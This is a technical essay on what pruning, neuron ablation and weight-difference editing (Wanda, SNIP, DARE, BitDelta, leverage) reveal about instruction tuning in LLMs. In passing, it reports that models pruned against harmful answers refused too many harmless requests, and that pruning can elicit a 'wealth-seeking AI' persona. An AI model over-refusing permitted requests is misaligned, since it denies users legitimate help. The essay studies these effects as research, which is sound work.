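Errors that build up over a long answer can't fully explain the result, because the tuned model also lost its lead on MMLU, which doesn't require one. General damage to the network would explain both losses.

Assuming that deleted neurons stored whatever the model lost also leads to odd conclusions. The same cut raised the base model's Lambada perplexity from 5.75 to 90, so the low-range neurons would have stored the ability to predict ordinary text, along with the facts, the arithmetic and everything that tuning added. The high-range neurons would then hold very little that these benchmarks can measure, although PPM keeps them because they are supposed to matter most.

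### Meta had already pruned this model

Llama-3.2-1B is an unusual model for this kind of test because Meta had already pruned and retrained it. According to the announcement post, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta pruned both the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step and adjusted the size of the weights. The post doesn't include the rule Meta used to choose which parts to remove.

If that rule worked well, the neurons that were easiest to spare were gone before Martra started. Further pruning would then reach useful neurons sooner than it would in a model trained at its full size. This may be one reason why the 1B model lost most of its small lead over chance on MMLU with the first 10% of pruning. But this is a guess, because Meta's retraining could have rearranged the network enough to create new spare neurons.

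Meta's changes may also have affected PPM's scores. A neuron's score depends on four extreme weights, and both the rescaling and the retraining could have altered them. A low range might therefore mean something different in this model than in one that didn't go through those steps.

The base and tuned models share this history, so it doesn't favour either one, but it does limit how far the result can be generalised. A test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the obvious next step, would not be fully independent, because that model was pruned from the same original.

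### Controls that would separate the explanations

Martra's experiment lacks several comparisons for which the storage hypothesis and general damage predict different results.

| Control | If low-range neurons store the gains | If pruning mainly damages the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prune random neurons | Tuned model keeps much more of its lead at equal damage | Lead disappears at equal damage |
| Prune high-range neurons first | Lead outlasts other abilities | Lead disappears with the rest |
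| Revert low-range neurons to base values | Most of the lead goes, and the text stays fluent | Costs no more than reverting random neurons |
| Prune lightly (5 to 30%) | Lead shrinks before other abilities suffer much | Lead shrinks along with other abilities |
| Use another model family | Low-range neurons again carry the gains | Loss again follows the overall damage |

PPM may well damage the model less than deleting the same number of neurons at random. If so, deleting a random 40% would eliminate the lead simply by doing more damage. A fair comparison with random pruning would therefore match the models by perplexity as well as by the number of neurons deleted, and would use several random sets.

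Pruning high-range neurons first is the natural reverse of the original experiment, but we may not learn much from it. If these neurons matter as much as the rule assumes, both models will collapse almost at once and score at the floor again. The test would have to start with very small cuts, perhaps 1% of the neurons or less.

Reverting neurons to their base weights avoids most of these problems, because it keeps the pretrained part of each neuron. A researcher would rank the neurons once, by their range in the base model. They would then take the lowest 40% in every layer of the tuned model and overwrite their gate, up and down weights with the base model's values. For comparison, they would do the same with the highest 40% from the same ranking and with several random sets of 40%.

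If the low-range neurons stored the tuning, reverting them would bring the tuned model down from 197 prompts to somewhere near 56, while reverting the high-range ones would lower the count only a little. If tuning had spread its gains evenly, reverting each set would lower the count by about the same amount. A model that mixes old and new weights can also malfunction because the two don't fit together, but reverting the random sets would show how much of the loss comes from that.

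Light pruning would be the easiest control to add, since Martra reports the tuned model only at 0, 40 and 60% pruning. At 60%, more than half of the neurons count as "low-range", so even a real effect would hardly narrow down where the gains are. Lighter cuts can be informative. When Salim and colleagues pruned a tuned model with a gradient-based rule, it still scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on IFEval at 10% and about 0.54 at 30%, well above its score at 50%.

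Any rerun should also make clear whether the tuned model's prompts use a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Martra used the evaluation program's default prompts and doesn't mention a template. Salim and colleagues used one. If Martra's tests ran without one, the tuned model received prompts in an unfamiliar format, and its 197 passes may understate what tuning had added.

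Most of these controls would take little computing time. Martra needed about five to six hours per model to run all 13 benchmarks at every pruning level on a single graphics card rented through Google Colab. Testing a second model family would take more work, and the best choice would be a base model and its tuned version from a developer who trained the network at its final size from the start.

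## What do ablations that choose neurons by activity or gradient find?

PPM and the other weight-only rules rank neurons without running any text through the model, but the range of a neuron's weights is not a reliable guide to how often it is active. Several research groups have instead fed text to a model, recorded what happened inside it and used that to decide what to remove. This is a more direct way to find the parts that an ability depends on, but those may not be the parts that tuning changed.

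### Two rules that look at the model at work

Wanda, a rule that Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the numbers that reach it:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. ‖X_j‖ measures how large input j tends to be, and equals the square root of the sum of its squared values over every token of a sample text. The rule removes the lowest-scoring weights of each output separately, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

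The inputs matter because large language models have a few internal features with values about 100 times larger than usual. A small weight on one of these features can affect the output more than a large weight on an ordinary one. Removing half of the weights in LLaMA-7B by size alone lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9%, while removing half with Wanda lowered it only to 54.2%.

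SNIP, which dates from 2019, estimates how much the loss on a chosen text would change if a weight were gone. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, adapted it to study a single behavior. Their loss L is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a particular response, so a low loss means that the model is likely to produce it. The score is

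I_ij = W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so the loss changes by about −I_ij. This is an estimate because the gradient describes small changes, and setting a weight to zero may be a large one.

In an invented example, an output has three weights, and raising the output by 1 would lower the loss on a single token by 0.3. The gradient for each weight is then −0.3 times that weight's input.

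| Weight | Input | Wanda score | Gradient | SNIP score | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.60 | rises by 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | rises by 0.15 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | +0.24 | falls by 0.24 |

Pruning by size alone would remove the weight of 0.2 first. Wanda removes the weight of 0.5 first and keeps the weight of 0.2 the longest, because its input is so large.

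Without their signs, the SNIP scores would rank the three weights in the same order as Wanda, because all three feed the same output and the example has only one token. Over a longer text, the two rules rank weights differently, since some outputs affect the loss more than others, and a weight that helps on one token and hurts on the next gets a SNIP score near zero.

The sign of a score shows whether a weight supports or suppresses the response. The first two weights push the output up, which makes the response more likely, so their scores are negative. The third pushes the output down, so its score is positive. Someone who looked for supporting weights but ignored the signs would remove the third before the second, because 0.24 is larger than 0.15, and this would make the response more likely. In practice, Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights with negative scores weakened the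 behavior they were studying, while pruning weights with positive scores strengthened it.

They ignored the sign only when identifying weights that matter to ordinary tasks, because they wanted to protect any weight that strongly influenced those tasks in either direction. They pruned only weights that ranked high for the behavior but not for ordinary tasks.

Both rules score single weights. The simplest counterpart for whole neurons is the activation a_j. This activation is also the input to the neuron's down weights, so a rarely active neuron gets a low Wanda score on all of them.

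### Neurons that are active on medical text

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions tuned for general instructions and for medicine. They ran 100 million tokens of medical papers through each model and recorded how active each neuron was. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, they then set the activations of the most active neurons to zero and tested the models on medical benchmarks.

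Silencing the top 1% of neurons cut performance by 20% on average, silencing the top 5% cut it by 62.6%, and silencing all the active neurons cut it by 93%. These losses are relative, so a 20% loss would lower a score of 70 to 56.

Most of what the models lost when their top 1% of neurons were silenced must have come from pretraining. On ten medical classification and multiple-choice tests, the medical version of Llama 3 averaged 72.4%, against 69.5% for its base model. The medical version of Qwen2.5 averaged 80.2%, against 75.2% for its base model. Tuning had therefore added three to five points, while a 20% loss from scores like these is about 15 points.

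The same study also tested removing only the tuning. The researchers subtracted the weight difference Δ from each of three medical models, which by definition should restore the model it started from. This nearly happened for two of them. Qwen2.5 fell from 80.2% to 74.4%, close to its base model's score, and Phi-3.5 ended at 78.9%, the same as its starting point to one decimal place. The medical Llama 3, however, fell to 25.3%, far below its base model's 69.5%. Something other than the loss of tuning must have caused that result. Only 55% of its answers were in a valid format, compared with 95% for the base model.

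Tanwar and colleagues also found that tuned models withstood the 1% ablation better than base models, especially in the Llama 3 series. In Martra's experiment, the tuned model lost much more than the base model. The experiments are too different for the results to contradict each other, because Tanwar and colleagues silenced 1% of neurons by activity, while Martra deleted 40% by weight range. But together the results are a reason not to conclude that tuning makes a model fragile in general.

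It's unclear why tuned models hold up better. Tuning may have given them more than one way to reach an answer, or they may just keep to the required answer format for longer when damaged. The study doesn't include an ablation of random neurons, which would help show whether the advantage is related to the medical neurons.

The activity records suggest that tuning left most of the network's workings unchanged. The researchers marked each neuron as active or inactive and compared the patterns in base and tuned models layer by layer. The differences were small in all three families, although in Llama they rose sharply in the last layers. Ranking neurons by activity would therefore probably select many of the same ones before and after tuning.

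### Neurons that are specific to maths or code

High activity on medical text doesn't make a neuron medical, because it may be just as active on recipes. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, dealt with this by comparing two kinds of text. Their score for a neuron is

(mean activity on target task − mean activity on other tasks) / standard deviation

The experiments used four tuned Qwen2.5 models, two for maths and two for code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The target texts were maths problems for the maths models and programming requests for the code models. The other texts were reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversations. A neuron with a high score is active mainly on the target task.

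The researchers first removed the neurons with the lowest scores. The table shows the percentage of problems each model still solved on GSM8K, which tests maths, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Neurons removed, least specific first | Maths 7B | Maths 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
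| 30% | 68.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 19.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

The 7B models kept more than half of their accuracy after losing 35% of their neurons. The small code model did much worse, losing more than a quarter of its accuracy by the time 10% of its neurons were removed. In all four models, removing the same number of neurons at random did more damage.

With the most specific neurons removed first, the models were close to failure at 5% and solved nothing at around 10%, and their output became meaningless. But their answers to the reading questions and conversations stayed fairly similar to those of the intact model. If this holds up, the top 10% are not simply neurons that every task needs. Similarity is a weaker test than accuracy, though, because a wrong answer can look a lot like a right one.

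Neurons with the same low score can also differ in how useful they are for maths. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with an average activity of 0.5 on maths and 0.8 on other text has the same difference as one with 0.1 and 0.4. The first may well be useful for maths, but the rule can remove both at the same time. This may be why accuracy falls faster as pruning goes on.

These results don't show what tuning did, because the study included no base models. A base model trained on a lot of mathematics would probably also have neurons that are active mainly on maths problems, and might fail in the same way without them. The specialised neurons could be attributed to tuning only if the same ablation did less harm to the base model's maths.

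Pruning can impair a model's ability to stop after its answer, which it learns largely from tuning. In Tanwar and colleagues' tests, the base Qwen2.5-7B stopped after its answer only 10% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 97% of the time. After losing 30% of its neurons, the 7B maths model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in endless repetition, often after a correct answer. Its ability to stop failed well before its arithmetic did. The pruning rule may be the cause, because it favoured removing neurons that were more active in conversation than on maths, and some of these may help to end a reply. But at the same level of pruning, the 7B code model repeated itself endlessly in only 11.5% of cases.

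### A handful of neurons that base and tuned models share

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would break a model. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. Then they silenced neurons, from most to least sensitive, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

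Ablating four neurons was enough to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the tuned model that Martra pruned, collapse. Its perplexity on WikiText rose from 17.9 to about 1.6 million. The largest models collapsed after the ablation of about as few neurons, three in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

The study uses "neuron" in a different sense from the one used so far. It treats each output of the gate, up and down matrices as a separate neuron, and most of the critical ones belong to W_down. These are therefore most likely entries of the feed-forward layer's output h, and all 8,192 of the layer's neurons in the earlier sense contribute to each entry. This makes it less surprising that a model collapses without them.

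The researchers then silenced the same positions in related models, including base models.

| Model | Positions silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (base) | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 7 | 4.35 | 33 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 7 | 4.25 | 21 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3.9 million |

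Ablating the neuron positions chosen in the tuned models crippled the base models just as thoroughly. Pretraining must have created the dependence on these neurons, and tuning left it in place.

These results provide a clear counterexample to the idea that whatever a deletion destroys was stored in the deleted part. With its seven neurons silenced, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 46.6% to zero on IFEval. By the reasoning that led Martra to low-range neurons, those seven would store everything the model had learned about following instructions. But the model also scored zero on six other benchmarks, including maths, code and factual questions, and the base models need the same neurons to produce any text at all. (The score could reach zero because Qin and colleagues automatically failed replies that were repetitive or incoherent.)

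In the same study, the researchers silenced up to 1,000 neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters, first in order of activation size and then, in a separate test, in order of gradient size. Perplexity rose only modestly in both tests. Both rankings had missed the few neurons that make the model stop working when they are silenced together.

One reason may be that these neurons compensate for one another. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, silencing any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Only silencing all four caused the collapse. Wanda and SNIP score each weight as if it were the only one removed, so neither can detect this redundancy.

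### Used by a task or changed by tuning

A neuron can matter to a task without having been changed by tuning, and vice versa. The critical neurons in the 70B models are essential both before and after tuning, whatever tuning did to their weights. Tuning might also change a neuron that is active only when the user asks for JSON, and researchers who tested ablations only on arithmetic would miss it.

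The SNIP score shows how the two get mixed up. Write g for the gradient and split a tuned weight into its base value and its change, W = W_base + Δ. The score splits in the same way:

W × g = W_base × g + Δ × g

In the earlier example, tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.51. If g is −2, the full score is 0.51 × −2 = −1.02, so deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 1.02. Tuning contributes 0.01 × −2 = −0.02 of that score, so reverting the weight to 0.50 would raise the loss by only about 0.02. A ranking by the full score depends almost entirely on the pretrained part. Using this method to look for the effects of tuning would mean ranking the weights by Δ × g alone, which requires the weights of both the base and tuned models.

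Wanda has the same problem. It multiplies the input by 0.51, of which 0.50 was there before tuning.

Comparing a neuron's activity in the base and tuned models also doesn't show whether tuning changed the neuron's own weights, because its activation depends on input from earlier layers. If tuning changes a weight in layer 3, neurons in layer 10 may become more active even though their own weights are unchanged. Those neurons would look like ones that tuning changed, and they would matter to the new behavior, but reverting their weights would do nothing. The attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that only pass on a signal are a similar case.

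Researchers can still use ablation to study tuning if they run it on both the base and the tuned model and compare what each one loses. This comparison can show how tuning changed the model's dependence on certain weights, even if it doesn't show which weights changed.

### Does tuning change what a behavior depends on?

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, made such a comparison using characters that a model can play. They fed a model a small set of answers in one character, scored its weights with a version of Wanda that uses average activity, and kept only the highest-scoring weights. The pruned model then tended to answer in that character without being told to. A contrastive version of the rule favoured weights whose inputs differed most between two opposite characters.

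The masks for opposite characters were nearly identical. For example, the masks for introverted and extraverted answers differed in only 1.3% of positions on average. A small part of each network distinguishes the characters, and they share most of the weights that the rule keeps.

For one character, a wealth-seeking AI, the researchers pruned both the base Llama-2-13B and an instruction-tuned version. With the Wanda-style rule, the base model chose the character's answer 54.5% of the time and the tuned model 59.5%. With the contrastive rule, the figures were 66.0% and 70.5%. Two other variants, which borrow from the SparseGPT pruning method, gave the tuned model an advantage of only half a percentage point.

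Ye and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning mainly stabilises the surface of a model's output, such as formatting and a helpful manner, and leaves the feed-forward pathways behind the characters largely intact. The scores are compatible with that but are weak evidence for it. They are all multiples of half a percent, as they would be on a test with 200 questions. If the test was that size, a gap of five points is ten questions and could be due to chance. The comparison also has no score for the tuned model before pruning, so that model may already have favoured such answers.

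The study by Orgad and colleagues is the most informative of the five about tuning, although it concerns harmful requests and not instructions in general. They used the signed SNIP score to look for weights that support answers to such requests but matter little to ordinary tasks. Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the model couldn't fall back on refusing. Performance on most other benchmarks hardly changed. The largest drop was in instruction following, partly because the pruned models refused too many harmless requests.

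The controls are stronger than in most studies of this kind. The researchers also pruned random weights, with the same number in each matrix and nearly the same distribution of sizes, and separately pruned the weights that came next in the ranking. Neither had the effect. The effective weights were therefore not distinguished by their size, which is all that a weight-only rule can measure. The method doesn't work for every ability, though. The researchers couldn't use it to separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

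They pruned base models and aligned models (those further trained to refuse harmful requests) at a range of levels, and measured how readily each model still gave harmful answers and how many factual questions it got right. In the aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, pruning reduced harmful answers first, while factual accuracy held up. In the base versions, a similar reduction in harmful answers came with a larger loss of factual accuracy. The other model families they tested showed the same pattern. The base Qwen models were a partial exception, but these already refused some requests, which suggests that their pretraining included some alignment data.

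The checkpoints of Olmo 3 show roughly when the change happens. After pretraining and after SFT, most of the apparent separation came from the model's tendency to refuse, and the separation collapsed when the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, some separation remained even with refusal disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training, showed no separation under the same test. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the separation, but preference training may be. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that, without a controlled experiment, they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment training from that of additional training of any kind.

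If their interpretation is right, tuning can make an ability from pretraining depend on fewer weights, or on weights that matter less to other abilities. Researchers would have missed this change in internal structure if they had ablated only the tuned model. The change is also quite different from adding new content to spare neurons, because the base model already had the ability.

The result doesn't show which weights tuning changed. It may have changed the 40,000 to 80,000 weights, or it may have changed others. For instance, it may have disabled other ways of producing the same answers, so that the model came to rely on these weights even though they had hardly changed. Pruning would have the same effect in both cases. Telling them apart would require subtracting the base model's values from the aligned model's at those positions and checking whether the differences are unusually large.

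## How large is the weight difference, and how much of it can be deleted?

Researchers can test what tuning added by deleting entries of Δ, which returns individual weights scattered across the network to their base values. How many changes a model can lose this way depends on their size and how they combine.

### How far each stage moves the weights

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the size of an update against the weights it started from:

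relative size = ‖Δ‖ / ‖θ_start‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every weight moved by 2%, as in the earlier example of 0.50 becoming 0.51, the relative size would be 0.02. For most stages, Shiromani measured the difference from the checkpoint just before.

| Stage | Models | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of late pretraining | Olmo 3 7B | 0.37 to 0.38 |
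| SFT | Olmo 3 7B | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| DPO | Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, Zephyr 7B | 0.0004 to 0.0014 |
| RLVR after DPO | Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B | 0.0007 to 0.0011 |
| RLVR straight from the base model | Olmo 3 7B | 0.0006 to 0.0015 |

In Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT moved the weights by 0.162, DPO by 0.0009 and RLVR by 0.0011. Even if the DPO and RLVR changes pointed in exactly the same direction, their sum would be about 1% of the SFT change. Almost all of the total Δ from base to final model therefore comes from SFT, including the earlier SFT for step-by-step reasoning.

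Olmo 3's weight difference is at the high end, though. Tülu 3's SFT stage changed Llama-3.1-8B's weights by only 0.026, and all of Qwen2.5-7B's tuning changed its weights by 0.013.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, compared base and tuned models with a different formula:

σ = Σ|W_base − W_tuned| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_tuned|)

For Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's tuned version of it, σ averages 0.016. The denominator counts the weights of both models, so σ is about half the change relative to the weights. For the example weight, it would be 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. So although the paper describes the difference as less than 2%, the average change in Llama-3.1-8B is about 3% of the average weight. This isn't the same quantity as Shiromani's, because squaring gives a few large changes more influence, but it is close to the 0.026 for Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model. In every model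 Wu and colleagues measured, σ was below 0.05, and it was smaller in larger models.

### Dropping changes at random

In 2023, Yu, Yu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that a tuned model can lose most of these changes and still work. Their method, drop and rescale (DARE), keeps each entry of Δ with probability p, sets the others to zero and divides the kept ones by p. (Some papers use p for the share dropped. Here it is always the share kept.)

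A change Δ therefore becomes Δ/p with probability p, and zero otherwise. Its mean stays the same:

p × (Δ/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = Δ

The mean of its square is p × (Δ/p)² = Δ²/p. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

Δ²/p − Δ² = Δ²(1 − p)/p

At p = 0.1 the variance is 9Δ², so the typical error in each weight's change is three times as large as the change. The model can still work because each output of a matrix adds up thousands of these changes, and their errors partly cancel.

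Suppose an output has 2,048 inputs and tuning makes each one raise the output by the same small amount c. The total shift is 2,048c. Independent errors add up only as the square root of their number, so the typical error after dropping is 3 × √2,048 × c, or about 136c, which is 7% of the shift. If the changes had the same size but random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 45c, while the error would still be 136c. Dropping works in the first case but ruins the output in the second, even though the changes are equally large and equally spread out in both.

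Yu and colleagues tested models that other developers had tuned by SFT for instruction following, maths and code. Deleting 90% of the weight changes generally did little harm to performance. With 99% deleted, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, but the 7B and 13B versions of WizardMath failed.

The rescaling is essential. With 90% of the changes dropped, rescaling kept the similarity between WizardMath-7B's internal states and the original ones above 0.95 (1 would mean the same direction). Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.68.

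In most of the tests, models did worse when they kept their largest changes than when they kept a random set, especially when few changes were left. Rescaling the largest changes lowered scores further. With 70% of the changes dropped, the 7B maths model scored 46.7 on GSM8K without rescaling and 0.4 with it, probably because the largest changes already make up a disproportionate share of the total, so multiplying them overshoots.

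The same study also deleted whole weights, including their pretrained part, from the tuned models. Deleting 10% of them cut WizardLM-13B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, from 67.2% to 8.6%, and WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score from 64.2 to 0.4. Both models had still performed well after most of their tuning changes were deleted. This is direct evidence for the main worry about Martra's experiment, that pruning a tuned model mostly measures the loss of what the model learned in pretraining.

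### Where random dropping fails, and two repairs

DARE stops working when the changes are large. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a tuned version of Code Llama. Code Llama is itself Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, because that Δ also includes the extra pretraining. Dropping 10% of the differences from Llama 2 cut the model's score on HumanEval, the programming test, from 63.4 to zero. As a rule of thumb, Yu and colleagues expect DARE to work when changes stay within about 0.002.

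In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the failures and proposed two repairs, called DAREx. They point out that preserving the mean isn't enough, because a model uses only one random draw, so the errors don't average out. They prove that the error in each output is bounded by an amount that grows with the size of the changes and the share dropped.

The first repair divides the kept changes by some number q larger than p. This makes the average change too small, at Δp/q, but reduces the variance to Δ²p(1 − p)/q². At p = 0.01, choosing q = 0.02 halves the average change and cuts the variance from 99Δ² to about 25Δ². Researchers can find the best q by trying several values on validation questions or, without labels, by choosing the value that changes the model's outputs least on a single batch of text.

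| GSM8K score | All changes | 5% kept, DARE | 5% kept, DAREx | 1% kept, DARE | 1% kept, DAREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 19.2 |

With 1% of the changes, all four models recover a good part of their score, but none gets close to the original.

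The second repair adds a penalty during tuning that keeps the weights near their base values, so the changes stay small enough to drop later. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, the older and much smaller model BERT scored 56 after ordinary tuning and 4 once DARE had dropped 99% of the changes. With the penalty, it scored 59 before dropping and 57 after. Developers can therefore tune a model so that it still performs well after most of its changes are dropped, but this result is weak evidence about the models they have already released.

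Deng and colleagues also found a released model with a large update, MetaMath-llema-7B, whose performance depends heavily on which changes are kept. Its average change is 0.017, and part of its Δ comes from further pretraining on mathematics. When DARE dropped 10% of the changes at random, the model's GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to 51.0, and at 30% it fell to zero. But when the researchers removed the smallest half of the changes, without rescaling, the model still scored 47.5. When they chose which half to remove using the Wanda rule, which also accounts for the size of the inputs, it scored 54.5.

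### Keeping only the signs

Instead of discarding changes, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept every change but discarded its individual size. For each matrix they stored one bit per weight, recording whether tuning had moved it up or down, and a single number α for the whole matrix:

Δ ≈ α × sign(Δ)

They started with α equal to the average size of the changes in the matrix, which minimises the squared error. They then adjusted only the α values until the compressed model's outputs matched the tuned model's as closely as possible on 800 short samples of web text.

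| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | 39.0 | – |
| Chat model | 22.7 | 45.3 | 6.56 |
| Signs, average size | 18.3 | 41.1 | 6.31 |
| Signs, adjusted size | 20.2 | 45.0 | 6.47 |
| Rank-128 approximation, adjusted | 11.8 | 43.3 | 5.85 |

With the adjusted sizes, the signs of the weight differences recovered 94% of tuning's improvement on TruthfulQA and 73% of its improvement on GSM8K. That is impressive for one bit per weight, though the paper's phrase "almost no performance drop" slightly overstates the GSM8K result.

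The last row of the table shows another way to compress Δ to about the same amount of memory. This method limits the changes in each matrix to combinations of 128 patterns, and it did worse than the base model on GSM8K. So the changes in this model don't reduce to a few simple patterns, even though their individual sizes can mostly be discarded.

The overall size of the weight changes cannot be discarded. With the signs and unadjusted α values, Llama-2-70B's chat model scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, below the base model's 44.8. After the adjustment it scored 51.4, close to the full chat model's 52.8. The researchers also asked Zephyr-7B for a casual slogan of fewer than ten words. It wrote something long and formal with the unadjusted α values, and a catchy line only slightly over the limit with the adjusted ones. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*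 (2024) likewise found that small errors in α can sharply lower performance, and that storing more bits per change improves it.

BitDelta sets every weight change to the average size and keeps its sign, and most of the gains from fine-tuning survive. This is evidence against the idea that a few weights with unusually large changes hold those gains. The signs seem to matter much more than the sizes. Shiromani cites an anonymous 2026 submission which found that randomising the signs of a weight edit removed its effect, while giving all its entries the same size preserved the effect.

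### How much an update changes the outputs

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behavior. Shiromani therefore introduced leverage, which compares an update with random changes of the same size:

ρ = effect of a small step along Δ / average effect of an equally small random step

The effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the step, which is zero when nothing has changed. For small steps, it grows with the square of the step's size. Shiromani computed it from exact derivatives over about 51,000 tokens of web text, chat, maths and code. A leverage of 1 means the update affects the outputs no more than random noise would.

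A second version, ρ_sign, uses a stricter comparison in which the random step keeps the place and size of every change and randomises only the signs. A high ρ_sign means that the changes reinforce each other, as in the example where all 2,048 inputs pushed the same way. In that example ρ_sign would be 2,048, and with random signs it would be about 1.

| Stage | ρ | ρ_sign (average) | Predicted damage at p = 0.1 |
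|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.87 | 10 |
| SFT | 5.4 to 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| RLVR after DPO | 410 to 665 | 408 | 0.02 |
| RLVR from the base model | 388 to 1,508 | 616 | 0.015 |
| DPO | 378 to 22,570 | 1,702 | 0.005 |

DPO makes tiny weight changes that work closely together. SFT's changes are more than a hundred times larger, but they affect the outputs only about five times as much as noise of the same size.

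Part of this contrast comes from how far training moves the weights. In Shiromani's own training runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, leverage fell as SFT went on, in one run from 267 to 35 as the update grew from 0.0002 to 0.0013 of the weights. DPO with the standard loss also lost leverage, but more slowly. When the SFT and DPO updates were both about 0.001 of the weights, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. A short, gentle SFT run may therefore have more in common with DPO than with the SFT stage of Olmo 3.

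### Predicting the damage from dropping

The last column of the table comes from a formula that links leverage to DARE. After random dropping, the error in each change averages zero, has variance Δ²(1 − p)/p and is independent of the other errors. Let F_i be the sensitivity of the outputs to weight i alone. The errors then produce an average KL divergence of about

½ × (1 − p)/p × Σ F_i Δ_i²

Randomising the signs of Δ produces an average of ½ × Σ F_i Δ_i², because the interactions between different weights cancel. By definition, Δ itself produces ρ_sign times as much. Dividing the effect of the errors by the effect of Δ gives

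relative damage = (1 − p) / (p × ρ_sign)

Damage is the KL divergence that dropping causes divided by the KL divergence that tuning caused, so a damage of 1 means that dropping shifts the outputs as much as tuning did. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.9/(0.1 × 1,702), or about 0.005, for DPO and 0.9/(0.1 × 3.2), or about 2.8, for SFT.

Shiromani tested the formula on six released updates to models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, keeping 50%, 10% and 1% of the changes. The formula fit the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B best. Measured damage there was 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%, against predictions of 0.2%, 1.9% and 21%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the damage was 4.8% with 50% of the changes kept and 53% with 10% kept, against predictions of 5.4% and 49%. Wherever the formula predicted damage below about 0.5, the measured damage was within a factor of 2.1 of the prediction.

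The formula holds only for small shifts in the outputs. When its prediction is above about 1, DARE has already failed and the formula no longer gives the amount of damage, so the 2.8 for SFT indicates only that DARE will fail. Shiromani tested six updates from similar stages but not the ones in the table, so the table's damage figures are predictions.

We can also solve the formula for the share of changes a model needs. If we tolerate a damage of 0.1, DPO with an average ρ_sign needs about 0.6% of its changes, while SFT like Olmo 3's needs about 76%.

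This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who dropped 90% of the weight changes from SFT models with little loss. Two differences probably explain it. Their models had small changes, and small SFT updates tend to have higher leverage. They also measured benchmark scores, and a model can still get the arithmetic right when it words its answers quite differently, which raises the KL divergence.

### What redundancy rules out

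If a random tenth of the changes is enough, no small set of individual weights can account for the gain from tuning. For example, if the changes were split at random into ten equal groups with no weight in common, adding any one group to the base model, with its changes multiplied by ten, would give a model close to the tuned one. The change to any one weight can't be essential, because the nine groups that don't include it also work.

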